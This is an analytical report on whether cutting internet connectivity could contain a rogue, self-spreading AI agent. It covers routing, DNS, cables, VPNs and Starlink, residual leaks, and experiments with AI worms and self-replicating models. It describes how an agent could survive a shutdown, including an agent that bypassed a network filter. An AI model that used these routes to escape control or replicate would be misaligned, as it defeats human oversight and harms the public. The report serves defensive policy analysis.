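If every Tier 1 provider withdrew its routes, the internet would break up into islands of directly connected networks, and an agent could continue to spread within each island. Suppose two copies of an agent run in homes in Lyon and Milan, and their internet providers connect directly at an exchange point. These copies could still reach each other. A third copy in Jakarta would probably lose contact with both, because smaller networks usually carry traffic only for their own customers, so few would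 provide another route.

These islands might be large. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) reports that content and cloud companies such as Google and Meta accounted for almost three quarters of the demand for international bandwidth in 2024, whereas backbone providers accounted for most of it in 2016. Much of the newer demand presumably comes from companies moving data between their own data centres, so it doesn't measure what home users do. But these companies also often connect directly to internet providers. A home whose provider had such a link to Google might still have Gmail after the backbone disappeared, and so might an agent in that home.

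Vermeer doubts that the United States could control enough of the backbone. There is no official list of Tier 1 providers, but one can guess which are most important from how many networks depend on them. He thinks most of them are outside the United States. If the government controlled only the American ones, it might cut off its own country and leave the rest of the world connected. Monitoring systems would also detect a withdrawal on this scale, and other networks might automatically filter or reverse the changes. Even if the government controlled every Tier 1 provider, a very capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks it had taken over.

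He adds that making the internet completely unreachable would require all of its roughly 200,000 networks to withdraw their routes. He gives no source for that number, which is more than twice as high as recent counts. Huston counted 77,900 networks with IPv4 routes at the start of 2026, and The ISP Column (2025) found 83,739 network numbers in the routing table on an ordinary day in May 2025. The lower number hardly makes a complete shutdown more realistic, because about 11,400 of the networks Huston counted carry traffic for others and could potentially provide a detour.

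A government could instead attack BGPSec, a security system in which routers check digital signatures on each other's route announcements. The certificates behind those signatures depend on five regional internet registries. By coercing the registries or stealing their keys, the government could revoke the Tier 1 providers' certificates without having to control each provider separately. Networks that use BGPSec would then reject those providers' routes, but other networks would be unaffected, and few networks use BGPSec. In a 2022 survey that Vermeer cites, only 15% of participants in a routing security programme had reviewed or tested an early version. The survey was not representative, but people in such a programme are probably more interested in BGPSec than most network operators.

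### Taking down the root of the domain name system

DNS is a hierarchy. If a DNS server has no stored information about example.org, it first queries a root server, which returns the addresses of the servers responsible for .org. Those servers direct it to example.org's own DNS servers, which return the site's IP address. Twelve operators run the 13 root servers, and each server has many copies, for a total of nearly 2,000 machines or groups of machines worldwide.

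If the operators shut down all the root servers, or made them give false answers, domain names would eventually stop working. Vermeer thinks this might be more feasible than controlling the backbone. Nine of the 12 operators are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all American allies. The nine American operators would not be enough, because a DNS server that gets no answer from one root server tries another. Even a single operator that refused to take part could keep names working if its machines could handle the extra traffic.

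The effect would also be slow, because DNS servers store the answers they receive and many network administrators keep a copy of the root file, the list that the root servers hold. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day. In that time, one machine with a connection of 100 megabits per second could send out about 200 copies of a 5-gigabyte model, if it found enough computers to receive them.

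After that day, copies of an agent could still reach each other if they had kept lists of IP addresses. An agent that had also saved the root file could skip the root servers and directly query the .org servers, which would still be running. Vermeer therefore considers it unrealistic to assume that a capable AI would depend on the root servers.

An agent might not need to be very capable to keep working without domain names, because the person who writes its program could include the root file and a list of addresses in advance, just as some malware comes with a list of servers to contact. An unprepared agent would probably have more trouble, since its browser and mail program rely on domain names. But most people's browsers and mail programs would fail too, so disabling domain names could disrupt ordinary users more than a well-prepared agent.

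### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

The third method is to unplug, cut power to or destroy the equipment. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet this way quickly enough to be useful. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchange points. PeeringDB, a database that networks use to find places to connect, lists more than 1,000 with at least two members. There were more than 600 active or planned submarine cables in early 2025, and TeleGeography now keeps profiles of more than 670 cable systems. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to pull out cables, and almost every government would have to agree.

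A more limited plan would target the busiest places. A few exchange points, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn in Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic, and each typically occupies a handful of buildings. Submarine cables reportedly carry more than 99% of traffic between continents. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. Connections would become slower and less reliable, and some regions might go offline completely, but the internet as a whole would keep working.

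He gives no calculation for this estimate, and he gives a reason to doubt it. Large content companies often bypass public exchange points through private links, private fibre networks and their own submarine cables. An exchange point can therefore carry a large share of the traffic between its members without carrying a large share of all internet traffic.

Even if the estimate is right, disrupting most traffic would not necessarily contain an agent. International internet bandwidth reached 1,835 terabits per second in 2025, according to TeleGeography. If an operation removed 99.9% of it, the remaining 1.8 terabits per second could still carry about 46 copies of a 5-gigabyte model, or more than 11 million short emails, every second. The agent would have to share this capacity with everybody else, and many places would have no connection. But a few successful transfers could be enough to restart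 the spread in a new country.

### How much traffic goes through Virginia?

The claim that 70% of all internet traffic goes through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, is almost certainly wrong, though local governments and newspapers have often repeated it. Vermeer's discussion of exchange points cites a 2016 paper that estimated the share at 50 to 70%. If that estimate were right, the county would be a good place to start a shutdown.

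*Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?* (Stronge, 2019) tested the claim in its title against TeleGeography's data. Only 23% of international internet capacity connected to the United States, and the Washington area accounted for a small part of that. Stronge later told Cardinal News (2025) that the case against the claim had become stronger, because the American share of international bandwidth use had fallen from 30% in 2019 to 25% in 2024. Miami, New York and Los Angeles each had more international circuits than the Washington area.

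| Measure | Share in Northern Virginia or the Washington area |
|---|---|
| US international internet capacity, 2019 | About 9% |
| US data centres, 2019 | 9% |
| US cloud zones (separate groups of data centres that cloud companies offer), 2019 | 30–40% |
| World data-centre capacity, measured by power, 2024 | 13% |

None of these measures is a share of internet traffic. International capacity leaves out traffic within a country, for example, and a data centre can use a lot of power without sending much data outside. But an area with such small shares of all of them seems unlikely to carry half of the world's traffic. Virginia's legislative auditors, who calculated the 13% figure, told Cardinal News that they left the 70% claim out of their report because they didn't believe it. The claim may have been true in the 1990s, when America Online was based in Northern Virginia.

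Northern Virginia is still the world's largest data-centre region, so disabling it would cause serious disruption. But without the 2016 figure, the case that a few attacks could stop most traffic is much weaker.

### When parts of the internet failed

Facebook's accidental outage on 4 October 2021 is the clearest recent example of a network withdrawing itself from the internet. According to Facebook (2021), a maintenance command meant to check the capacity of its internal backbone disconnected all of its data centres, and a bug kept a safety check from stopping the command. Facebook's DNS servers automatically withdraw their BGP routes when they lose contact with the data centres, so the rest of the world could no longer reach the servers.

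Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, describe the same events from outside Facebook. They work at Cloudflare, which runs a large public DNS service, and saw a burst of routing changes at 15:40 UTC. About ten minutes later the name facebook.com stopped working and didn't work again until 21:20. WhatsApp and Instagram failed too.

Some of Facebook's routes survived its 2021 outage. Loyola University Chicago's *Facebook Outage of 2021* reports that one of facebook.com's addresses remained reachable for much of that time, although hardly anyone could find it without DNS. Cached DNS records had expired after five minutes. A program that had saved the address could have contacted the machine there, but it probably could have done little else because the company's backbone was down.

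The rest of the internet kept working, even though people and apps repeatedly tried to reach Facebook. Martinho and Strickx report that DNS services received 30 times as many requests as usual, but Cloudflare's still answered most of its requests in under 10 milliseconds. Requests for Twitter, Signal and similar services increased as people looked for alternatives. One company could take its own network offline within minutes, but that didn't disconnect anyone else's. A global shutdown would require thousands of independent networks to do the same, or a much smaller number of backbone providers to cut off most of the others.

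Facebook's repair suggests that recovering from a global shutdown could be difficult. Its engineers couldn't connect to the data centres remotely, so they had to travel there and get through security measures designed to keep intruders out. The loss of DNS had also broken many of their usual tools for dealing with outages. Restoring everything at once was risky because a sudden jump in traffic and power use could have caused new failures. The company had practised for large outages, but never for the loss of its whole backbone. After a global shutdown, thousands of companies could have similar problems at the same time, and their engineers couldn't rely on the internet to ask each other for help.

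Cable failures usually cause less disruption where there are other paths. Two submarine cables in the Baltic Sea failed on 17 and 18 November 2024. In an analysis for RIPE Labs, a site run by Europe's internet address registry, Aben found that data took longer to arrive on 20 to 30% of the measured paths, but saw no sign of increased packet loss. The measurements didn't show which paths had used the damaged cables, but the delays suggest that traffic took longer routes. Berkman Klein Center's *A Deep Dive Into the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts* (2024) quotes the researchers' explanation that the region has a variety of backbone connections and has exchange points in many places.

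Such detours matter because cables take time to repair. *How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea* (Aben and Vaquero Ortiz, 2025) lists repair times of about ten days for each of the two November failures and 33 days for another cable that failed in January 2025. In the Red Sea, three cable systems failed at once in February 2024, and Houthi attacks on shipping delayed the start of repairs for five months, according to TeleGeography. A government that cut cables at sea to stop an agent couldn't quickly reconnect them when the danger had passed. Switching off the equipment where the cables come ashore would be much easier to reverse.

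Some countries depend heavily on a single building. In 2011, most of Egypt's submarine cable circuits led to the Ramses telecoms centre in Cairo. A fire there in July 2025 killed four people, severely disrupted the country's internet and telephone services, and forced the stock exchange to suspend trading. Huston traced a sudden change in global routing data to four Egyptian networks. Losing a major hub can therefore cause serious trouble for a country while most of the internet keeps working. An attack on the largest hubs would probably have similarly uneven effects, with agents surviving where more connections remained.

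These accidents are an imperfect test of Vermeer's methods because they affected only one company, a few cables or one building, and everyone else could help with repairs and carry the diverted traffic. A coordinated attack on many hubs would leave fewer alternative routes, which could become overloaded. The accidents are some evidence that partial damage won't stop the internet, but we can't tell from them how much damage would.

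### Could slowing the agent be enough?

Vermeer concludes that a shutdown by any of the three methods might hinder or contain a rogue AI, but people would still have to remove it by other means and organise the removal without the internet. He considers a complete shutdown unlikely and warns that even an incomplete one could do enormous damage to society.

A measure that only slows an agent might still be worthwhile if defenders used the time well. Suppose there are 5,000 copies and their number doubles every day. After ten days there would be about 5.1 million. If damaged connections slowed the spread so that the number doubled only every five days, it would take 50 days to reach that total. Defenders would gain 40 days to find the security flaw that the agent uses, write a fix and install it on vulnerable computers.

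Security fixes normally reach computers over the internet, so a shutdown that slowed the agent but kept millions of owners from downloading the fix might achieve little. Defenders would do better with a partial shutdown that left some connections open for updates, emergency communication and the people repairing the network. The agent could try to use those connections too, so defenders would have to restrict them to a small number of trusted machines.

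Vermeer also suggests that governments might first release specialised AI programs to find and delete the rogue AI, then restrict the internet to slow down any remaining copies. That order makes sense because the programs would need the network to reach infected machines. Nobody has built programs that could do this reliably, and such programs might get out of control too.

A global shutdown would rarely be justified against an agent weak enough for it to stop, and an agent dangerous enough to justify one might find a way around it. There could be exceptions, such as an agent that was very good at breaking into computers but depended on DNS because nobody had prepared it for a shutdown. Governments would have to recognise this weakness in the first hours, before the agent or its operator could fix it.

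Many governments and companies could act at once, each on the networks it controls, if they made agreements before a crisis. Vermeer thinks such local, regional and national measures are more promising than the United States trying to shut down the internet on its own. Governments could also decide in advance which connections engineers would need for repairs, and test whether those connections still worked when the others were off.

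## Can VPNs and satellite links defeat a cutoff?

A VPN can get an agent past a filter, but it can't bring a disconnected computer back online. It relays the agent's traffic through another server, so the internet provider sees only that server's address. If the provider blocks a webmail service that an agent uses to send fraudulent invoices, the agent can still reach the service through a VPN. If the provider disables the whole line, the agent can't reach the VPN server either.

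A satellite link or a foreign mobile network can defeat a disconnection because neither depends on the domestic provider. During Iran's January 2026 shutdown, the monitoring group NetBlocks listed workarounds known from censorship research. According to Total Telecom (2026), the list consisted of shortwave and amateur radio, phone masts near the border, Starlink satellite internet terminals, and phones that connect directly to satellites, and did not include VPNs.

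| Type of cutoff | VPN | Another domestic provider | Foreign phone mast | Satellite terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line disabled | No | Yes | Near a border | Yes |
| Chosen sites blocked | Often | If it doesn't block them too | Near a border | Yes |
| Only approved sites allowed | Rarely | If it has no such list | Near a border | Yes |
| Whole country disconnected | No | No | Near a border | Yes |

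The last column applies only if nobody jams the signal and the satellite company doesn't disable the terminal. Satellite traffic normally comes down at a ground station and continues over ordinary networks, so during a global shutdown a terminal could reach only the parts of the internet that still worked.

### How well VPNs work against filters

Iran's filters blocked most foreign traffic in June 2025, but Aceto and colleagues report that circumvention efforts kept millions of Iranians partly connected, though that figure is only a rough indication. In January 2026, when the authorities let almost nothing through, no tool that relied on an ordinary Iranian connection worked.

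VPNs became useful again once Iran restored limited internet access in late January. More of them worked than in the first days of the shutdown, and people needed them to reach Instagram, Telegram and YouTube. Before the shutdown, Iran had blocked both Tor, which relays traffic through several volunteers' computers, and Psiphon, which switches between connection methods. Afterwards, tests found that Psiphon was still blocked but Tor was not. Iranians were still using VPNs to visit blocked sites in October 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests*.

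A government can block a VPN connection without decrypting it, by collecting the addresses of VPN servers or inspecting packets for signs of the methods that VPNs use. VPN developers respond by adding servers and disguising their traffic, so a particular VPN may work one week and fail the next. An allowlist blocks even unrecognised VPN servers, because it permits only approved addresses. The main exception is a VPN that shares an approved address. Russian sites registered as online shops have offered such VPNs.

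It is hard to measure how many people get past a cutoff, because someone who connects through a VPN appears to websites to be in the VPN server's country. Aceto and colleagues also note that the usual monitoring tools can hardly detect satellite connections.

An unreliable VPN may be enough for an agent, because the agent can resume work whenever the VPN connects. An agent that uses a cloud model needs the VPN if the network provider blocks the model's address. A self-hosted agent needs it only if the provider blocks sites that its tools use.

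### Starlink in Iran

A Starlink terminal is a flat dish and a Wi-Fi router that people can install in minutes. The dish connects to satellites about 550 kilometres up, so its traffic bypasses the filters at Iran's international gateway.

The usual estimate is that Iran has about 50,000 Starlink terminals. Michigan Public (2026) in January and The Straits Times' *How Starlink is helping Iranians evade wartime internet blackout* (2026) in April both attributed this figure to Ahmad Ahmadian, whose organisation Holistic Resilience helps Iranians evade censorship. Several other reports repeat the figure, but it is still one activist's estimate. Activists also say the number grew after parliament made using Starlink a crime in the summer of 2025.

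Iran has roughly 90 million people, so 50,000 terminals would be one for every 1,800. Many owners share their Wi-Fi with neighbours and friends. If each terminal served ten people, about half a million Iranians would have access, or 0.6% of the population. Activists told Michigan Public that SpaceX had stopped charging its subscription fee in Iran, but the company didn't confirm this. The terminals cost thousands of dollars on the black market.

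Reports describe the penalties differently. Euronews (2026) reports that owning a terminal can bring six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten can bring up to ten years. The Straits Times reports sentences of five years for sending videos that the authorities consider a threat to national security, and up to 25 years in wartime. The authorities have also used drones to search rooftops for dishes, which need a clear view of the sky.

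They also interfered with the signal. A terminal uses GPS to work out its position, which it needs to find the satellites, and an expert quoted by Supercluster thinks Iran probably jammed the GPS signals. *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) describes data from one terminal that suggest the authorities also sent out false GPS signals. That terminal lost 20% of its packets and never had a stable connection during 24 minutes of operation.

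Other estimates are higher. Euronews reports losses of up to 40% in parts of Tehran. The most widely repeated figure, 80%, came from Amir Rashidi of the human rights charity Miaan Group, and Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* (2026) traces it to anonymous users in his network. It may be accurate for some places at some times, but Aceto and colleagues report that other areas had milder interference or none, so it is a poor guide to the whole country.

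Filter.Watch (2026), a group that monitors Iran's internet, cites an analysis that found short messages could still get through when 30 to 80% of packets were lost, even though web browsing and video calls were nearly impossible. If four out of five packets are lost, each one has to be sent five times on average. A 20-kilobyte email with a fraudulent invoice takes about 14 packets, so the computer would have to send about 70. For a 5-gigabyte model, it would have to send nearly 17 million. Ordinary transfers also slow down sharply when packets are lost, so the model might never arrive. Like the slow 2G service in Kashmir, jamming would do much more to stop an agent from copying itself than from sending invoices.

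In October 2026 the head of Iran's National Cyberspace Center said, without explaining how, that Iran had disabled Starlink terminals during the January protests. Iran may have disabled some of them, but Iranians used Starlink again during the shutdown that began in February, so any outage can't have lasted long.

In *What Iran's Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink*, van der Geest (2026) argues that a government can still restrict satellite internet by interfering with the signal, seizing equipment and imprisoning users. This is true for any one user the police find, but less true when 50,000 terminals are in use at once.

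Some Iranians turned to Noghteha, an app that uses Bluetooth to pass messages between nearby phones without the internet. It had more than 72,000 downloads from 8 to 10 January, though many of the people who downloaded it presumably did so before the shutdown took effect or lived abroad. A similar app could carry short messages between copies of an agent in the same neighbourhood, but it wouldn't connect them to a bank or a mail service.

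### SpaceX's own off switch

Iran had to fight Starlink without SpaceX's help. When SpaceX cooperates, it can simply disable a terminal, as it did in Myanmar.

Compounds near Myanmar's border with Thailand hold hundreds of workers, many of them victims of trafficking, who defraud people online. In February 2025, Thailand cut internet links to five areas with such compounds. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* describes how the compounds' operators turned to Starlink. In April 2025, eight large compounds had 2,492 Starlink connections, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Some of that growth came before the cutoff, since Starlink was already common in the compounds by February.

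That October, SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centres, according to The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*. SpaceX reportedly missed some. CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* found that the scammers also built at least 25 new compounds deeper inside Myanmar, and that people in at least 13 of these used Starlink between March and May 2026.

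SpaceX began a wider round of cutoffs on 2 July 2026. By August, some scam operators had switched from Starlink back to fibre-optic cable, local sources said in Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. These operators had moved from cable to satellite and back within 18 months. One resident complained that a paid-up Starlink connection could barely support two phones. These are anonymous accounts from a conflict zone, but they suggest that SpaceX made its service nearly useless to the scammers without taking them offline.

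The July cutoffs also affected people who had nothing to do with scams. At one online school, 40 of 270 students stopped connecting, according to Internazionale's *La ribellione indebolita dai capricci di Starlink* (2026). On 1 September, an air strike killed five people at a mine after a terminal in the mine's warning system was disconnected.

SpaceX used a stricter method in Ukraine, where Russian troops had obtained terminals through other countries and registered them to front men. Carnegie Politika reports that Russia was attaching the terminals to attack drones by the end of 2025. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX first made terminals stop working above 75 kilometres per hour, then allowed only those on an approved list. On 5 February 2026, Russian troops reported failures along the front. Ukrainian units that hadn't registered their terminals in time also lost service, according to bne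 IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*.

A Ukrainian cyber unit, the InformNapalm community and the activist Serhii Sternenko then tricked Russian troops into revealing nearly 2,500 more terminals by convincing them there was a way around the restrictions. Ukraine's defence ministry said these no longer worked either, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's defense ministry reports successful operation targeting Russian Starlink terminals* (2026). Russia's defence ministry claimed that losing Starlink had made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with its own troops' complaints.

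Ukraine's own military service, Starshield, was later restricted. In October 2026, terminals began without warning to lose their connection above about 160 kilometres per hour. SpaceX restored the service on 24 October, but Ukraine reported the same problem in November. Engadget's *Zelenskyy says Starshield has been slowed again, endangering Ukraine's defense* describes conflicting reports about whether the White House or SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, ordered the first restriction. SpaceX denied making any change in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026). Another government that relied on SpaceX to contain an agent might also struggle to find out who controlled access to the network.

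### Location, accounts and rival services

SpaceX can disable specific terminals because it knows where each one is and which account it belongs to, according to an engineer who has built internet infrastructure in the United States (Euromaidan Press, *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, 2026). It can therefore refuse service to an area, an account, any terminal moving too fast, or every terminal that isn't on an approved list.

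SpaceX can't tell from any of this what a terminal is used for. A scam compound and a clinic may be in the same town, and a household with a harmful agent looks like any other household. SpaceX would have to rely on complaints or traffic patterns, just as a cable company would. In case A, where the owner refuses to stop an agent on a known machine, SpaceX could close the owner's account once somebody had linked the complaints to that account.

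Ukraine's approved list worked because Russian soldiers couldn't register. Such a list would be much less useful in case B, where thousands of people don't know they have the agent. They would register honestly, and their agents would stay online.

The off switch also works only if every satellite company with coverage uses it. Eutelsat OneWeb and Inmarsat already operate in Asia, and the Stimson Center lists Amazon Leo and several Chinese services that plan to compete with Starlink. A customer whom SpaceX disconnects might buy a terminal from a rival. Amazon would probably comply with an American court order, but a Chinese company might not. For now, Starlink's dominance makes satellite internet easier to control than it would be with five or six large providers.

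Phones that connect directly to satellites could make a cutoff harder to enforce. A government can look for a dish on a roof or stop one at the border, but it can't do much about a feature in millions of ordinary phones. Aceto and colleagues found no reports that anyone in Iran used this kind of connection during the January shutdown. A phone would probably get a much slower connection than a dish, though an agent that sends invoices doesn't need a fast one. The satellite operator could still refuse service to chosen phones or areas.

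Foreign phone masts can also be switched off, but the neighbouring government decides whether to do it. In 2024 Thailand's telecoms regulator began checking masts along the border to stop them from serving the scam compounds on the other side.

### An owner with a second link and an agent without one

A cutoff is much less likely to work if the owner has prepared for it. Someone who earns money from a harmful agent can pay for a satellite connection or a second provider in advance. When the first connection fails, the agent's web requests go out over the other one. The agent doesn't have to do anything clever, and the model may never receive any sign of the change. The price would deter few serious criminals. Scam operators in Myanmar paid 100,000 to 300,000 baht for a satellite terminal on the black market, about three to ten times the normal price.

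An agent that has to find a link without help is in a much weaker position. If only a filter blocks it, it may be able to get around the filter with software. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter in September 2026. A typical home agent runs on a much weaker model and would probably be worse at this, but filtering alone isn't a safe way to contain a capable agent.

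If the line is dead, software can't replace the missing equipment. The agent can't put a dish on the roof or carry the computer across a border, so it can use only a connection the computer can already reach, such as a phone hotspot the owner has connected it to before. Otherwise it needs a person's help and can't email anyone to ask for it. The owner might help unknowingly by connecting the laptop to a neighbour's satellite Wi-Fi to read the news.

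### What a 1% leak means

During Iran's long shutdown in 2026, NetBlocks put connectivity at about 1% of its earlier level. Suppose a similar cutoff leaves 1% of the machines with a harmful agent online. In case B, 5,000 machines each send 100 fraudulent invoices a day, or 500,000 in total. With only 50 machines online, the total would fall to 5,000 a day. Some people would still lose money, but the cutoff would prevent 99% of the invoices.

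In case C, the agent is spreading around the world, and one connected copy may be enough to carry it across the border. If each machine has an independent 1% chance of keeping a link, the chance that at least one of *n* machines keeps one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Machines with the agent | Expected number online | Chance that at least one is online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
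| 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |

To keep that chance below 5% with 5,000 machines, the government could let no more than about one machine in 97,000 keep a link. Iran left a far larger share connected, even though it controls its gateway and imprisons people for owning a dish.

Machines' chances of staying online aren't really independent, because some kinds are much more likely to stay connected than others. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that only about 4,000 Iranian machines were still answering scans on 18 March, 0.4% of the number before the shutdowns. Most of those still reachable through the state gateway belonged to mobile operators and the state's own network. An agent on home computers would therefore have had less than a 1% chance per machine of staying online through the ordinary network, although the scans would have missed anyone using Starlink. An agent inside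 a telecom company would have had a much better chance.

The leak also matters more if domestic services keep running, as they partly did in Iran from February. One machine with a satellite link could then relay messages between foreign copies and thousands of domestic copies that have no foreign connection of their own.

Even without such a relay, a cutoff that leaves a small leak may only delay the spread. If the number of connected copies doubles every day, 50 copies become 5,000 in just under a week. Jamming could make it very slow to send a 5-gigabyte model out of the country, but only one copy has to get through. After that, the agent can spread over undamaged connections abroad.

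## What would keep running without a connection?

A local model keeps running after a cutoff because its parameters are in the computer's own memory and producing each word takes only arithmetic on the computer's own chips. If somebody unplugs the network cable halfway through an answer, the model finishes the answer, and the agent program runs the next tool as usual. A tool that reads a local file still works, but one that loads a web page returns an error.

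How an agent responds to losing its connection depends on the model and the instruction. A good model may move on to the parts of the task it can do offline, while a weak one may repeat the failed request for hours. Ellis's home models fell into endless loops even with a working connection. Either way, the agent keeps running until the task ends, the program crashes, the power fails or a person stops it.

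Cutting the connection does keep an agent's output on the machine. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a local model on an isolated machine cannot "phone home", even if somebody has trained it to leak secrets. The model can still write the secrets to a file, but the file stays on that machine.

### Which harms need the internet?

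| Harm | Possible offline? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or encrypting the owner's files | Yes | Permission to change the files |
| Collecting passwords or recordings | Yes, but the agent can't deliver them | Space on the disk |
| Misusing attached equipment | Often | Equipment that works without its maker's servers |
| Breaking into computers in the same building | Yes | A reachable computer with a security flaw |
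| Sending fraudulent invoices | No | An email account and a bank account |
| Breaking into distant computers | No | A reachable computer with a security flaw |
| Sending messages to thousands of strangers | No | Accounts on a messaging service |

When an agent is offline, the permissions its owner gave it limit what it can do more than the lost connection does. Matsuoka notes that an agent without permission to change protected data can't delete it. But an agent that can write to every disk, including a backup disk the owner has left plugged in, can destroy both copies of the family photographs without a connection.

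Without an internet connection, an agent can still use equipment such as a printer or camera on a USB cable. Many devices on the home Wi-Fi also accept commands from a computer in the same house. Others take commands only from their maker's servers, so the agent couldn't control them after a cutoff. The risk is much greater in a factory, where an internal network may connect computers to pumps or ovens. Cutting the factory's internet connection would block outsiders from that equipment but wouldn't stop an agent already on the internal network.

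Some harms can begin offline and finish later. Suppose an agent has saved a list of companies and writes one fraudulent invoice a minute during a week-long cutoff. It will have 10,080 invoices when the connection returns. At 20 kilobytes each, they total about 200 megabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send in 16 seconds. A mail service's daily sending limit on each account would slow this down considerably.

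In the table, the agent has no network beyond the building. A national cutoff may still leave it a domestic network, since much of Iran's kept running in 2026, though badly. In Heidarkhani (2026), *Internet shutdown pushes Iranians onto distrusted domestic apps*, one user reports that uploading a single picture could take an hour. At that speed, as on Kashmir's 2G service, an agent could hardly copy a model to another city, but it could still send short messages.

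### A worm on 33 computers

The worst case offline is probably an agent spreading through the network of a company, university or hospital. Two experiments in 2026 tested parts of this scenario.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model released in 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual computers that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and nobody helped the worm after the start.

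On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 security flaws, took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 computers and started working copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper puts the share of computers under the worm's control at 73.8%, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats that figure, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% seems to be the share of identified flaws that the worm exploited.

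Only 44% of single attempts gave the worm control of the target, mostly because the model made mistakes in its code. The worm spread as far as it did because different copies kept trying the same computers. This took time, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. Older worms that repeat one fixed attack can spread much faster.

The conditions favoured the worm. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every computer, and none of the computers had antivirus software or an active firewall. Every computer could also reach every other one, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that real company networks are messier, with old systems and security tools that would make it harder for the worm to spread.

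The effect of a cutoff also depends on where the worm's model runs. Of the 33 computers, 28 had no GPU, so the copies of the worm on them sent their requests to a model elsewhere. In the researchers' scenario, that model initially ran on machines outside the company that the worm had taken over earlier. If the company had cut its internet connection on the first day, the worm might have lost its model before it controlled a GPU inside the company. A cutoff a week later could have come too late, because the worm might have controlled one by then.

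To save equipment, the researchers also served all the copies from a shared pool of GPUs, which made the model easier to run than it would be in practice. In a separate test, the worm successfully set up its own model on a GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts. That is good enough for a worm that can retry, but the times in the main experiment are probably too short.

The last of these conditions was a stock of software packages that stood in for internet downloads. A copy often needs extra software before it can run, and the worm had trouble installing it offline. In the experiment, the worm copied itself to 88% of the computers it controlled. It would probably have done worse without the stock, although nobody has tested how much worse.

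A cutoff would also keep the worm from getting descriptions of new flaws. Guan and colleagues added three computers with flaws that became public only after the model's training. With access to the published descriptions, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A disconnected worm could use only the descriptions it had already saved. However, the cutoff might also keep the company's computers from receiving fixes for those flaws.

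### Copies that carry their own model

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. The agent had to break into a server, copy a complete model and agent program to it, and start the model there. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

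| Model running the agent | Attempts, without refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could not copy themselves because they are closed models, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The rates also exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all its runs. But refusals are a weak protection in an open-weight model, because its user can retrain it or describe the task differently.

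In another test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy could have continued if the researchers hadn't stopped it. NVIDIA's guide suggests this model for home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, though in this test it ran on much larger data-centre GPUs.

A cutoff would have prevented that chain, since each server was in a different country. It would also have blocked the runs in which the agent downloaded the model from the website Hugging Face. But in most successful runs, the agent copied the model directly from the machine it was on. The new copy then needed nothing from outside, so the agent could have done the same between two servers in one room without the internet.

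The targets were again easy, since each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers gave the agent its address. Each also had enough GPU memory and disk space for a copy, which few computers have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers would be the main obstacle outside a laboratory. An agent might have nowhere to put a second copy in a house with one gaming computer, but it would have many places to put one in a university's AI laboratory.

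Both groups built their agents to spread, so the results don't show that an ordinary agent would try to. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its 2025 evaluations. Matsuoka's review of incidents up to August 2026 does include agents that crossed security boundaries on their own. An agent told to sort photographs is still unlikely to spread itself, but a criminal could instruct it to.

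### What dividing the network would prevent

A company can limit this kind of spread by dividing its network into segments and blocking most connections between them. Suppose a company has 300 computers and the worm gets onto one. If every computer can reach every other, and the worm infects 62% of them as in the experiment, it ends up on about 185. If the company has ten separate segments of 30 computers, the worm ends up on about 19.

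Segmentation could also cut the worm off from its model. If the company keeps its GPU servers in one segment and its office computers in another, copies of the worm on the office computers can't send requests to the servers. Those copies would need a small model that runs on an ordinary processor, which would probably make many more mistakes than the model in the experiment.

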